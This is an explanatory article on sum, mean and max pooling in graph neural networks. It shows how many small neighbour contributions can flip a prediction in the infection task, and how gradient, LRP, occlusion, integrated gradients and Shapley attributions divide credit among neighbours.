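# Max and sum pooling in graph neural networks: sensitivity to the number of neighbours, and what explanation methods show

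## How a graph neural network combines neighbours, and what an explanation assigns to them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. In a social network, the nodes are people, and an edge may stand for friendship or physical contact. Every node has a feature vector, which is a list of numbers describing it. For an atom, the numbers might encode the element and how many hydrogens are bonded to it. Edges can also have features, such as whether a bond is single or double, and they can have a direction, from a sender to a receiver.

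The neighbours of a node are the nodes that share an edge with it, and the number of neighbours is its degree. Degrees vary widely. A carbon atom in an organic molecule has at most four neighbours, while in a contact network one person may have two and another two hundred. A model has to handle nodes of all these degrees with the same weights.

### One layer of message passing

Most graph neural networks in use today work by message passing. The framework goes back to Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who showed that at least eight earlier models fit a single scheme. They wanted to predict quantum-mechanical properties of small organic molecules, and in their version a node simply adds up what its neighbours send. Later descriptions leave the method of combination open. In the notation of Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications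 Across Domains*, a survey of the field, one layer is

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is node $v$'s vector after $l$ layers (initially its feature vector), $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ contains the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$.

Each neighbour $u$ sends $v$ a message, a vector that the function MSG computes from the two nodes' current vectors and the edge between them. The aggregator combines all the incoming messages, however many there are, into one vector. UPDATE then merges that vector with $v$'s current one, and the result goes on to the next layer. MSG and UPDATE usually contain trained weights, which are the same for every node in the graph. In the plain cases, the aggregator has no weights.

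After two layers, a node's vector depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after $L$ layers it depends on everything up to $L$ steps away and nothing beyond.

To predict something about a node, the network applies a last function to the node's final vector. To predict something about the whole graph, such as a molecule's solubility, it first combines the nodes' vectors into one using a readout, which is an aggregator that runs over all the nodes instead of one node's neighbours. A readout over a molecule of sixty atoms is much like pooling over sixty neighbours, so most of what holds for pooling at a node also holds for a readout.

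### Any number of messages, in any order

Like graph neural networks, image networks build up their answer from small neighbourhoods. A typical image filter covers a patch of three by three pixels and has a separate weight for each of the nine positions, such as the top left or the middle. This works because "top left" means the same thing everywhere in the image.

Unlike the pixels of an image, the nodes of a graph have no inherent order. A file lists them in some order, but that order is arbitrary, and renumbering the atoms of a molecule changes neither the molecule nor its solubility. A network with a separate weight for "the first neighbour" would change its prediction after the renumbering. Bahi gives this as the reason why nobody can define convolution on graphs by sliding an image-style filter over the table of edges. A readout must be invariant, meaning that relabelling the nodes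 leaves its output unchanged. A layer must be equivariant, meaning that relabelling the nodes relabels the outputs in the same way, so that each person in a contact network keeps their own prediction.

A network could in principle learn that the order of the neighbours is irrelevant, but *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) explains why this can be hard. There are $n!$ ways to list $n$ objects, and an ordinary network that takes them as a plain list might, in the worst case, treat each ordering as a new situation. Ten neighbours already have 3,628,800 orderings. The paper instead requires the aggregator to give the same result for every ordering and to accept a variable number of arguments. Its examples are the sum, the mean and the maximum.

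Summing over neighbours causes problems because the number of neighbours varies. An image filter also sums its weighted inputs, but a 3×3 filter has nine terms both in training and afterwards, whereas the number of terms in a graph depends on the data. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) draws this contrast and notes that a graph network may have to aggregate over a very large neighbourhood, where many small contributions can add up.

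### Sum, mean and max pooling

Suppose first that every message is a single number, and call the messages arriving at a node $m_1, \dots, m_d$, where $d$ is the node's degree. Sum pooling returns $\sum_i m_i$, mean pooling returns $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i m_i$, and max pooling returns the largest of the $m_i$. The sum is therefore the mean times the degree.

If three neighbours send 5, 4 and 1, the sum is 10, the mean is 10/3 and the maximum is 5. The table shows a few variations.

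| Messages | Degree | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 1, each ten times | 30 | 100 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 1 and twenty-seven zeros | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 1 and one 8 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 8 |

In the second row, only the size of the neighbourhood changes, and the sum rises from 10 to 100 while the mean and max stay the same. More generally, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) state in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* that the mean is the same for any number $k$ of copies of every neighbour, and that max pooling treats any number of identical neighbours as one. The sum is therefore the most expressive of the three, which is an advantage when the prediction depends on a count or a total.

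The other rows show that the result in the second row does not hold for all added neighbours. Adding copies leaves mean pooling unchanged, but adding twenty-seven neighbours with a value of zero reduces the mean by a factor of ten while leaving the sum unchanged. Max pooling stays the same only if no added neighbour exceeds the current largest value.

A sum of 100 can cause a problem because it goes into UPDATE, whose weights are fixed once training ends. If no node in the training graphs ever had a sum much above 10, then nothing in training determined what UPDATE does with 100. Depending on the task and on what the network learned, UPDATE may do something sensible, or it may push the prediction over a threshold that has nothing to do with the neighbourhood's content.

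Some papers use a "normalised" sum that is not the mean. For example, *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) divides the sum by the number of nodes in the whole graph. In a graph of 100 nodes, this gives 0.1 for the first row of the table and 1 for the second, so the result still grows tenfold with the neighbourhood. Results about this aggregator may therefore not hold for the plain sum or the mean.

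Real messages are vectors, often with 64 or more entries, and each position in the vector is a channel. Sum and mean pooling work on each channel separately, and this causes no surprises. Max pooling also works on each channel separately, and here it does matter, because the largest value in one channel can come from a different neighbour than the largest value in the next. Take three neighbours:

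- A sends (5, 0, 2)
- B sends (4, 3, 1)
- C sends (1, 2, 6)

Max pooling gives (5, 3, 6), taking the first value from A, the second from B and the third from C. None of the three sent this vector, because max pooling selects the largest value in each channel separately rather than keeping the most important neighbour and discarding the rest. With 64 channels and no ties, at most 64 neighbours can supply a value to the aggregate. If a node has a thousand neighbours, at least 936 of them supply nothing, and deleting them all together would leave the aggregate unchanged.

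The channels are usually learned features rather than raw ones. In the max-pooling version of GraphSAGE, a well-known graph network from 2017, the network multiplies each neighbour's vector by a learned matrix, applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then takes the maximum in each channel. A person who checks which neighbour supplied the maximum may therefore have no ready name for what that channel represents.

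### Three kinds of attribution

An attribution is a number that an explanation method assigns to one input (a neighbour, an edge or a single feature) for its contribution to one prediction. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, sort the methods for explaining single predictions into four families: those that use gradients or hidden features, perturb the input, decompose the output, or fit a simpler stand-in model. The basic attributions below come from the first three. In what follows, $f$ is the network's output and $x_i$ is an input.

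**Gradient:** how much would the output change if this input changed slightly?

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

**Relevance:** how much of the output belongs to this input, if the inputs have to share all of it?

$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i$$

**Occlusion:** how much does the output change when this input is gone?

$$f(G) - f(G \setminus i)$$

The relevance formula gives a condition that the $R_i$ must meet, but not a way to compute them. The usual method is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. LRP starts at the output, whose relevance is the output value, and works backwards. At each unit, it divides the unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input's contribution in the forward pass (its activation times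 the connecting weight). An input whose contribution opposed the result gets a negative share.

A very small function is enough to show that the three numbers need not agree. Let $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the output is 2. The gradient for $x_1$ is 1, since a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount. LRP divides the 2 in proportion to the contributions +3 and −1, and so gives $x_1$ a relevance of 3 and $x_2$ a relevance of −1, which add up to 2 again. For occlusion, let removal mean setting an input to zero. Without $x_1$ the output falls from 2 to 0, and the ReLU stops it from falling further, so $x_1$ gets 2. The same input has received 1, 3 and 2, and there is no mistake in any of them. (For $x_2$ all three happen to give −1.)

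The ReLU causes the gap between relevance and occlusion. Without it, both give 3 and −1, as does the gradient multiplied by the input. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that this agreement holds for any graph network with a single linear layer. Networks used in practice are not linear, so choosing a method also means choosing which question to ask about them.

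People confuse the questions, most often by reading a gradient as an input's contribution to the output. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) points out that gradient-based sensitivity explains the variation of a function, not its value. A common variant squares the gradient, which also discards the sign. Yuan and colleagues add the problem of saturation. Where the output hardly responds to any small change, every gradient is close to zero, even for the inputs that produced the output.

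Relevance also has weaknesses. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the shares to add up to the output does not determine a unique division. They construct a division that meets this requirement but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which is implausible for most problems. In practice, the neighbours' shares often do not add up exactly to the output. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that the network's constant (bias) terms absorb some of the relevance.

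The arithmetic of occlusion is simple, but the comparison may be odd. Greying out one pixel of a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but removing one bond from a molecule may leave something that is not a possible molecule, so the network is run on an input unlike anything in its training data. "Removing a neighbour" can also mean either cutting the edge or deleting the node. In a one-layer network, both have the same effect on the receiving node. In a deeper network, deleting the node also removes it from the neighbourhoods of other nodes, along with any influence it had on the target through them.

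The other two methods can't directly score edges that have no features, because there is no input to assign a gradient or relevance to, even though the presence of the connection may be the whole reason for the prediction. He et al. get around this by giving every edge a weight of 1 and differentiating with respect to that weight. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest collecting relevance at the intermediate steps of message passing, where the path from one node to another is visible.

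It is unclear how far these explanations can be trusted on real data. He and colleagues cite a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues in which, on some datasets, existing explanation methods struggled to do better than choosing edges at random. It therefore makes sense to start with a problem where the right explanation follows from the rules, such as the infection task, in which a network predicts who is sick after a disease has spread one step along the edges. Both in this task and on larger graphs, the questions are how the prediction changes as a node gains neighbours and which neighbours get the credit.

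## Many small contributions and a wrong prediction in the infection task

Baldassarre and Azizpour devised the infection task for their 2019 workshop paper, which was, to their knowledge, the first work to focus on explaining the decisions of graph networks. They trained networks on the task with max pooling and with sum pooling and compared the results.

### The rule and the training graphs

Each graph represents a group of people. A person is sick or healthy, and some of the healthy people are immune. Directed edges represent virtual or in-person relationships. The disease spreads for one step, in which each sick person infects everyone at the other end of their in-person edges, except those who are immune. The network has to predict who is sick afterwards, including those who were sick from the start.

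For a healthy person without immunity, the answer depends only on whether at least one sick neighbour has an in-person edge to them, not on how many do. For an immune person, the neighbours don't matter. This suits max pooling, and Baldassarre and Azizpour recommend max for identifying local properties and sum for counting over a whole graph.

Every node has four features. Two encode whether the person is sick and whether they are immune, and the other two are noise that the network should learn to ignore. Edges have one informative feature and one noise feature. The yes-or-no features take the values −1 and +1 instead of the usual 0 and 1. Gradient methods work equally well with either coding, but LRP does not, because it always assigns a relevance of 0 to an input of 0. If "healthy" were coded as 0, LRP could never attribute a prediction to a person being healthy.

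The training set contains 100,000 graphs of at most 30 nodes. The Barabási–Albert algorithm generates them by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few hubs and many nodes with few neighbours. The validation and test graphs have up to 60 nodes. The graph neural network has one message-passing layer, with small ReLU networks as its message and update functions. It gives each person a score, which is positive for "sick" and negative for "healthy".

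The larger graphs can also have a higher proportion of people who are sick at the start, up to 40% compared with at most 10% in the training graphs. A training graph therefore had at most three sick people, so no node had more than three sick neighbours. A larger graph with 60 people can initially have more than twenty sick people.

### An immune node among sick neighbours

Baldassarre and Azizpour report that both kinds of network perform well, but that sum pooling fails in "some corner cases". In the one they show, a person surrounded by sick people is immune, so the right answer is "healthy". Only the max network gets this right. They attribute the sum network's error to small contributions adding up over a large neighbourhood, and the max network's success to its insensitivity to the number of edges.

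One example proves that the failure can happen but is very little evidence of how often it does. The paper doesn't report a failure rate, how many sick neighbours it takes to change the prediction, or whether another sum network, trained from a different random start, would make the same mistake.

The paper compares three explanations of the max network's correct prediction. The gradient and LRP identify the person's immunity as important, but guided backpropagation does not. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which leaves only the inputs that push the output up. It discards immunity because immunity pushes the output down.

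The same split appears in more detail for a second immune person, in a larger graph and again with a max network. The gradient on the "immune" feature is negative, so the person would be more likely to become sick without it. Guided backpropagation highlights a sick neighbour, which is an unlikely reason for staying healthy. LRP assigns most of the negative score to the person's own features, which are "weakly counteracted" by positive contributions from the neighbours.

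Those weak positive contributions are worth noticing. According to the rule, the neighbours of an immune person should contribute nothing, yet even in a network that gets the answer right, they push the score up a little. Max pooling lets through only one such push per channel. Under sum pooling, every sick neighbour adds another. (For the sum network that fails, the paper discusses the prediction and not the attributions, so what the three methods would credit there is an open question.)

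### How small contributions add up

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a person's own immunity contributes −2 to the score and that each sick neighbour leaks +0.3. With $d$ sick neighbours, the two networks compute

$$\text{sum: } -2 + 0.3\,d \qquad\qquad \text{max: } -2 + 0.3 = -1.7$$

| Sick neighbours | Sum score | Sum network's probability of "sick" | Max score |
|---|---|---|---|
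| 1 | −1.7 | 15% | −1.7 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 25% | −1.7 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 45% | −1.7 |
| 7 | +0.1 | 52% | −1.7 |
| 20 | +4.0 | 98% | −1.7 |

The sum network's prediction is correct with three sick neighbours, the most possible in any training graph. It changes at the seventh neighbour, and by the twentieth it is wrong with 98% confidence, so a user who only double-checks uncertain predictions would miss the error.

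With max pooling, the network makes the same prediction for an immune person with one sick neighbour as for one with twenty, as long as the added neighbours are copies of the first. Checking one such case therefore settles the others, but the shared prediction can still be wrong. If the leak were +2.5, the max network would be equally wrong about both people.

### A degree sweep

The same comparison works as a test on any trained network:

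1. Build a small graph with an immune target node and one sick neighbour that has an in-person edge to it.
2. Run the network and record the target's score. The raw score is better than the probability, which barely moves once it is near 0 or 1.
3. Add an exact copy of the neighbour, with the same features (including the noise) and the same kind of edge to the target, and record the score again.
4. Continue well past the largest neighbourhood in the training data, and plot the score against the degree.

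Copying neighbours changes the degree and keeps everything else fixed. The 60-node test graphs also change the size of the graph and the proportions of sick and immune people, so they can't isolate the effect of degree. In a network with several layers, a neighbour's message also depends on the neighbour's own surroundings, so those have to be copied too.

In a one-layer network with sum pooling, if every copy sends the message $m$, the aggregate is $d \cdot m$. The update function consists of linear maps and ReLUs, so the plotted score is a piecewise linear function of $d$ with a limited number of bends, and its last segment continues forever. If that segment slopes upward, the network will classify an immune person as sick at some degree, even if the plot ends before that point. In the invented example, the score has no bends and crosses zero at $2 / 0.3 \approx 6.7$ neighbours. If the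 last segment is flat and below zero, adding more copies will never cause an error.

A max network is a useful control because its plot must be exactly flat. If it isn't, there is a mistake in the test.

The immune node is only one of the cases where the rule fixes the answer regardless of degree. These are the others worth sweeping:

| Target node | Neighbour to copy | Right answer at every degree |
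|---|---|---|
| Healthy, not immune | Sick, virtual edge | Healthy |
| Healthy, not immune | Healthy | Healthy |
| Healthy, not immune, with one sick in-person neighbour | Healthy | Sick |

The last row tests for accumulation in the opposite direction. If each healthy neighbour lowers the score slightly, enough of them can outweigh the one sick neighbour, and the network will miss a real infection. A result from Baldassarre and Azizpour hints that this could happen. They found that, in a graph where everyone is healthy, LRP divides a sum network's correct negative score into several negative contributions, the largest of which comes from the person's own health.

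### What the attributions look like with twenty neighbours

In the invented example with twenty sick neighbours, the score of +4 consists of −2 from immunity and twenty contributions of +0.3. The example is linear, so relevance and occlusion assign the same numbers. If someone sorts these attributions by absolute value to see why the network called this person sick, immunity comes first, even though it lowers the score. It is more than six times as large as any other entry. The twenty identical values follow in arbitrary order. The top five entries add up to −2 + 4 × 0.3 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

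Leaving out the negative entries doesn't help much. The list then begins with a few sick neighbours at +0.3 each, which looks like an ordinary infection, and a reader can't tell from it that the number of neighbours is the problem. Removing neighbours one at a time isn't informative either, because each removal only lowers the score from 4.0 to 3.7, and it takes fourteen removals to change the prediction.

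Adding up the attributions by group makes the cause visible:

| Group | Members | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own immunity | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sick neighbours, in person | 20 | +0.3 | +6 |

The table should give both the average and the number of members. With three sick neighbours the average would also be +0.3, but the total would be only +0.9, too little to overcome the immunity. Individual neighbours have no more influence in the larger group, so their number alone made the difference.

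The groups should be based on the features (sick or healthy, virtual or in person) and chosen before looking at the attributions. A group picked for its positive attributions will have a positive total for any prediction. LRP values are meant to add up to the score, so it makes sense to add them within a group. For occlusion, it is safer to remove the whole group at once, because in a nonlinear network the effects of single removals need not add up to the effect of removing the group.

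Some explanation methods are poorly suited to showing many small contributions. The widely used GNNExplainer learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge so that the weighted graph still gives the original prediction. Most implementations also penalise the total weight to keep the explanation small, as He and colleagues describe. In the invented example, any seven of the twenty edges are enough to keep the prediction, and there are 77,520 ways to choose them. The penalty favours dropping the other thirteen edges, although they contribute exactly as much as the seven that are kept.

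The weights also have no sign. He and colleagues trained a one-layer sum network to decide whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and found that GNNExplainer gave zero weight both to neighbours that counted against the prediction and to irrelevant grey ones. Adding up these weights therefore can't show that one group outweighed another. They propose running the method again with the opposite prediction as the target and subtracting the results. In their test, this came very close to the plain edge gradients (an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same pattern).

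### Whether sum pooling is at fault

It would be easy to conclude that sum pooling can't handle immunity. In fact a sum network can represent the infection rule exactly, for any number of neighbours. One way to do it uses the fact that a message may depend on the receiver as well as the sender. For neighbour $u$, let $s_u = 1$ if $u$ is sick and $p_u = 1$ if the edge is in person, and let $i = 1$ if the receiver is immune; otherwise each of these is 0. For a receiver who is healthy at the start, the network could compute

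$$m_u = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_u + p_u - i - 1), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_u m_u - 0.5$$

The message is 1 if the neighbour is sick, the contact is in person and the receiver isn't immune. Otherwise it is 0. An immune person with a thousand sick neighbours therefore receives a thousand zeros, so the score stays at −0.5.

A solution also exists if the messages carry no information about the receiver. Let $k$ be the number of sick in-person neighbours, which a sum network can easily obtain. Two ReLUs in the update function can then cap the count at one:

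$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(k) - \mathrm{ReLU}(k - 1) - 2i - 0.5$$

The first two terms together give 0 when $k$ is 0 and 1 for any larger $k$. The score is +0.5 for a person without immunity who has at least one such neighbour, and never above −1.5 for an immune person.

So the failure comes from what the network learned, and the training graphs did little to favour either of these solutions. A cruder network could just count sick neighbours, giving people with $k$ of them a score of $0.3k - 0.15$ if they aren't immune and $0.3k - 2$ if they are. Under the rule, immune people never get infected, but this network predicts that they do once they have seven sick neighbours. It would still make no mistakes in training, where nobody had more than three. Training also favours confident predictions, but multiplying both scores by ten would make the network far more confident on the training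 graphs without changing the number of neighbours at which it fails.

This account fits the reported failure, but nobody has confirmed it by examining the failing network's weights. An easy test would be to retrain on graphs with a larger proportion of sick people. If the small number of sick neighbours in training is to blame, this should move the crossing to a higher degree or remove it.

Evidence from another task also suggests that sum networks can score well without learning the rule behind their data. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained networks with sum pooling to fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled edges between entities. They then looked for sound rules, which are if-then rules in the logic language Datalog whose conclusions the network predicts on every possible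 dataset. The networks often reached high to near-perfect accuracy, yet no rule was sound for them, even on benchmarks built from Datalog rules. Adding facts to the input could always overturn a prediction that a rule called for.

Morris and colleagues also tried setting weights to zero during training if their magnitude was below a cut-off. As they raised the cut-off, more of the outputs behaved consistently and they could extract more sound rules, but accuracy fell. In the infection task, such a cut-off might remove the small contribution from each sick neighbour.

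Their guarantee would cover only half of the problem, though. It applies to outputs that depend only on non-negative weights, where new facts can raise the score but never lower it. The network can then no longer miss the infection of a person with one sick neighbour and many healthy ones. But the guarantee doesn't keep an immune person's score low as sick neighbours accumulate, which requires a leak of exactly zero or a cap.

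Max pooling has a corresponding weakness. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that networks with max pooling and non-negative weights cannot count a node's connections. This is harmless here because the infection rule does not depend on a count.

### Later versions of the task

Later researchers have reused the infection task many times, but none of the versions below appears to vary the number of neighbours on purpose, and most change what the model has to predict. In *torch_geometric.datasets.InfectionDataset*, from the popular software library PyTorch Geometric, the model has to predict the length of the shortest path from an infected node, although the dataset is credited to the 2019 paper. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar version by Faber and colleagues, on a random directed graph with 1,000 nodes,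 50 of them infected, and a 0.4% chance of an edge from any node to any other.

He and colleagues trained a four-layer sum network on graphs with these same settings, and it reached perfect accuracy on the test graph. This is weak evidence against the 2019 failure, because the test was very unlikely to trigger it. On average, a node in such a graph has about four incoming edges, and 0.2 incoming edges from infected nodes. The chance that a given node has seven or more infected neighbours is roughly one in a billion. The graphs also contain no immune nodes, and the training and test graphs are equally dense.

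In other versions of the task, infection is random. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), each carrier infects its neighbours with a fixed probability at every step. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) simulates 500 people who meet in pairs. When a sick person meets a healthy one, the disease spreads with probability 0.1 if both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise.

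This changes which aggregator suits the task, because the risk now depends on the number of sick contacts, and max pooling over identical contacts would discard that number. The risk is 10% after one masked meeting with a sick person and $1 - 0.9^7$, or about 52%, after seven.

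## Two sick neighbours and what each explanation method credits

Baldassarre and Azizpour also compare max and sum pooling on a healthy person without immunity who has two sick neighbours. Either neighbour alone would be enough to infect this person. All three explanation methods they tried (the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP) identify only one of the two neighbours when the network uses max pooling, but both when it uses sum pooling.

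Like the case of the immune person, this result comes from a single graph. But a larger sample matters less here, because most of the result follows from the arithmetic of sums and maximums. We can use the same arithmetic to work out the answers for three untested methods and when the result should fail.

### Three messages under sum pooling

In this example, a person has three neighbours, A, B and C, who send the messages 5, 4 and 1 in a single channel. A and B are sick. C is healthy, and its message of 1 is a small leak like the ones that added up around the immune person. The output $f$ is the aggregate itself, which keeps the pooling step separate from the rest of the network, so $f$ is 10 under sum pooling and 5 under max pooling.

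Two more attribution methods are useful here. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, in this case a person whose neighbours all send 0, and moves in a straight line to the real messages. It averages each message's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the message:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i}(t\,m_1, \dots, t\,m_d)\; dt$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here, neighbours join one at a time, and each one's contribution is the change in the output when it joins. A neighbour's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

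Under sum pooling, every message enters the total once with the same weight, so all the gradients are 1. Guided backpropagation gives the same numbers, since it only alters negative gradients. LRP divides the 10 in proportion to 5, 4 and 1. The gradients stay at 1 all the way from the baseline, so integrated gradients returns the messages themselves. Adding or removing A changes the sum by 5 no matter who else is there. LRP, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value therefore all give (5, 4, 1). These values don't depend on the number of neighbours, so A still gets 5 if two hundred more people send messages.

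With mean pooling, the occlusion scores depend on how a neighbour is removed. Setting its message to 0 gives each neighbour a score of a third of its message, or (1.67, 1.33, 0.33). Deleting the neighbour also changes the number that the mean divides by, so A gets 0.83 and B gets 0.33. Without C the mean rises from 3.33 to 4.5, so C gets −1.17 and looks like evidence against infection, even though its message is small and positive.

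### The same messages under max pooling

Only A's 5 reaches the output. Raising it slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, and slight changes to B or C have no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0). Guided backpropagation gives the same values.

LRP needs a special rule for a maximum, because there is no weighted sum to divide. The simplest rule passes all the relevance to the neighbour with the largest message, which gives (5, 0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the same result. It averages gradients along a line on which all the messages are scaled by the same factor, so A's message stays the largest and B gets no credit.

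Under occlusion, removing A lowers the maximum from 5 to 4, which is B's value, and removing B or C changes nothing. The result is (1, 0, 0). The gradient has the same values, but its 1 is a rate of change, while occlusion's 1 is the drop in the maximum. LRP gives A the whole 5 because A supplied the maximum, whereas occlusion gives A only the 1 by which it exceeds B.

The Shapley value has a short derivation, known as the airport game because the same sum divides the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths of it. The idea is to cut the maximum of 5 into slices:

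1. All three messages reach the slice from 0 to 1. Whoever joins first supplies all of it, and each neighbour is first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.
2. Only A and B reach the slice from 1 to 4, which is worth 3. Whichever of them joins first supplies it, so each gets 1.5.
3. Only A reaches the slice from 4 to 5, so A gets 1.

A's total is 1/3 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.83, B's is 1.83 and C's is 0.33, and together they make 5. For $d$ non-negative messages, sorted from the smallest $m_{(1)}$ to the largest $m_{(d)}$ and with $m_{(0)} = 0$, the value for the $k$-th is

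$$\phi_{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{m_{(j)} - m_{(j-1)}}{d - j + 1}$$

The last column of the table changes B's message to 5.

| Method | Sum (5, 4, 1) | Max (5, 4, 1) | Max (5, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | depends on the tie rule |
| LRP (winner takes all) | 5, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | depends on the tie rule |
| Integrated gradients | 5, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | depends on the tie rule |
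| Occlusion | 5, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 5, 4, 1 | 2.83, 1.83, 0.33 | 2.33, 2.33, 0.33 |

So integrated gradients and occlusion would also have given B no credit. Of these methods, only the Shapley value gives B any credit with the original messages, because it also includes cases where A is absent.

The formula covers only the aggregate. If a nonlinear update function follows, an exact calculation generally requires running the network on every subset of neighbours, which means more than a million runs for twenty neighbours. In practice, people sample some of the orders instead.

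### Ties and near-ties

When two neighbours each send a message of 5, occlusion gives every neighbour a score of zero, because removing either A or B leaves the other's 5 in place. A reader who took these zeros literally would conclude that the neighbours had nothing to do with the infection.

The gradient has no unique value at a tie, so the value used depends on the software. PyTorch, for example, has one maximum function that passes the whole gradient to a single tied input and another that divides it evenly among the tied inputs. Two programs that compute the same predictions can therefore give different explanations.

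Near-ties are probably more common than exact ties in trained networks, and LRP's explanation is unstable for them too. With the messages 5, 4.99 and 1, LRP gives A all 5 units. Raising B's message by 0.02 changes the output by only 0.01 and barely changes the Shapley values, but LRP then gives all the credit to B.

In the infection task, two sick neighbours with in-person edges may differ only in their noise features. If the network has learned to ignore those features almost completely, the two messages are nearly equal, and the small effect of the noise may decide which neighbour gets the credit.

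The methods differ more in larger neighbourhoods. Suppose that $n$ sick neighbours all send 5. Under sum pooling, each gets 5. Under max pooling, winner-take-all LRP gives 5 to one neighbour and nothing to the others, occlusion gives nothing to any of them when $n$ is 2 or more, and the Shapley value gives $5/n$ to each. With twenty sick neighbours, each one's Shapley value is 0.25, so a cut-off that hides small attributions could hide all twenty.

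### Several channels, several winners

With max pooling, more than one neighbour can receive relevance. In a larger graph, also with a max network, Baldassarre and Azizpour found that LRP explained one infection by assigning positive relevance to a sick neighbour and negative relevance to a healthy neighbour with a virtual edge. With one message-passing layer and winner-take-all relevance, this can happen only if the two neighbours supplied the maximum in different channels.

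In the three-channel example from the introduction, A sends (5, 0, 2), B sends (4, 3, 1) and C sends (1, 2, 6), so max pooling gives (5, 3, 6). If the output is the sum of the three channels, it equals 14.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (winner takes all) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 4.17 | 6.17 | 14 |

Every neighbour has the largest value in at least one channel, so every neighbour gets some relevance. LRP ranks A above B, but the Shapley value ranks B above A, because B's value in the first channel is a close second and LRP gives no credit for that. Occlusion accounts for less than half of the output, because when a neighbour is removed, the next-largest value in the channel usually limits the drop.

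Having 64 channels helps if different neighbours have large values in different channels. It helps much less when two neighbours are sick in the same way, because one of them can have slightly larger values in every channel that matters.

### A sum network that hides both neighbours

Sum pooling does not always give complete explanations. A network that follows the infection rule exactly is a counterexample.

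Two of the sum networks described earlier can represent the rule. For a person who is healthy at the start and not immune, with $k$ sick in-person neighbours, the first gives a score of $k - 0.5$. The second caps the count at one, with a score of $\mathrm{ReLU}(k) - \mathrm{ReLU}(k-1) - 0.5$. Both predict "sick" whenever $k$ is at least 1. With two sick neighbours, each of whom sends a 1, the attributions are as follows:

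| Method | Each neighbour, without the cap | Each neighbour, with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| LRP | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 |

With the cap, the score stops rising after one sick neighbour, so with two, neither a small change nor removing one neighbour affects it. LRP gives each neighbour +1 through the first ReLU and −1 through the second. These cancel, so the entire positive score goes to the bias terms. Integrated gradients does better because its path starts at zero and the score rises over the first half of that path, which gives each neighbour half a unit.

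Redundancy therefore causes the same trouble whether the network removes it in the pooling step or in the update function. In the 2019 paper, the gradient credited both neighbours, so the network's score must still have responded to each of them. That makes the explanation complete, but a score that keeps rising with every sick neighbour can also push an immune person over the threshold. The good explanation and the wrong prediction may have the same cause.

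### Repairs for max pooling

Baldassarre and Azizpour discuss two ways of getting relevance to the neighbours that lost. One of them, which they trace to the LRP literature, leaves the forward pass alone and treats the maximum as an $L_p$-norm on the way back:

$$\max_i m_i \approx \Big(\sum_i m_i^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The approximation gets better as $p$ grows. Multiplying each message by the norm's gradient gives it a share of the relevance proportional to $m_i^p$, so B gets some too. They object that the relevance can spread to unimportant inputs. They give no numbers, but suppose two sick neighbours each send 5 and fifty healthy ones each send 1. With $p = 2$, the sick neighbours contribute 2 × 25 = 50 and the healthy ones contribute 50 × 1 = 50, so half of the relevance goes to people who had nothing to do with the infection.

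| $p$ | Share of the fifty healthy neighbours | B's share for the messages 5, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 4% | 29% |
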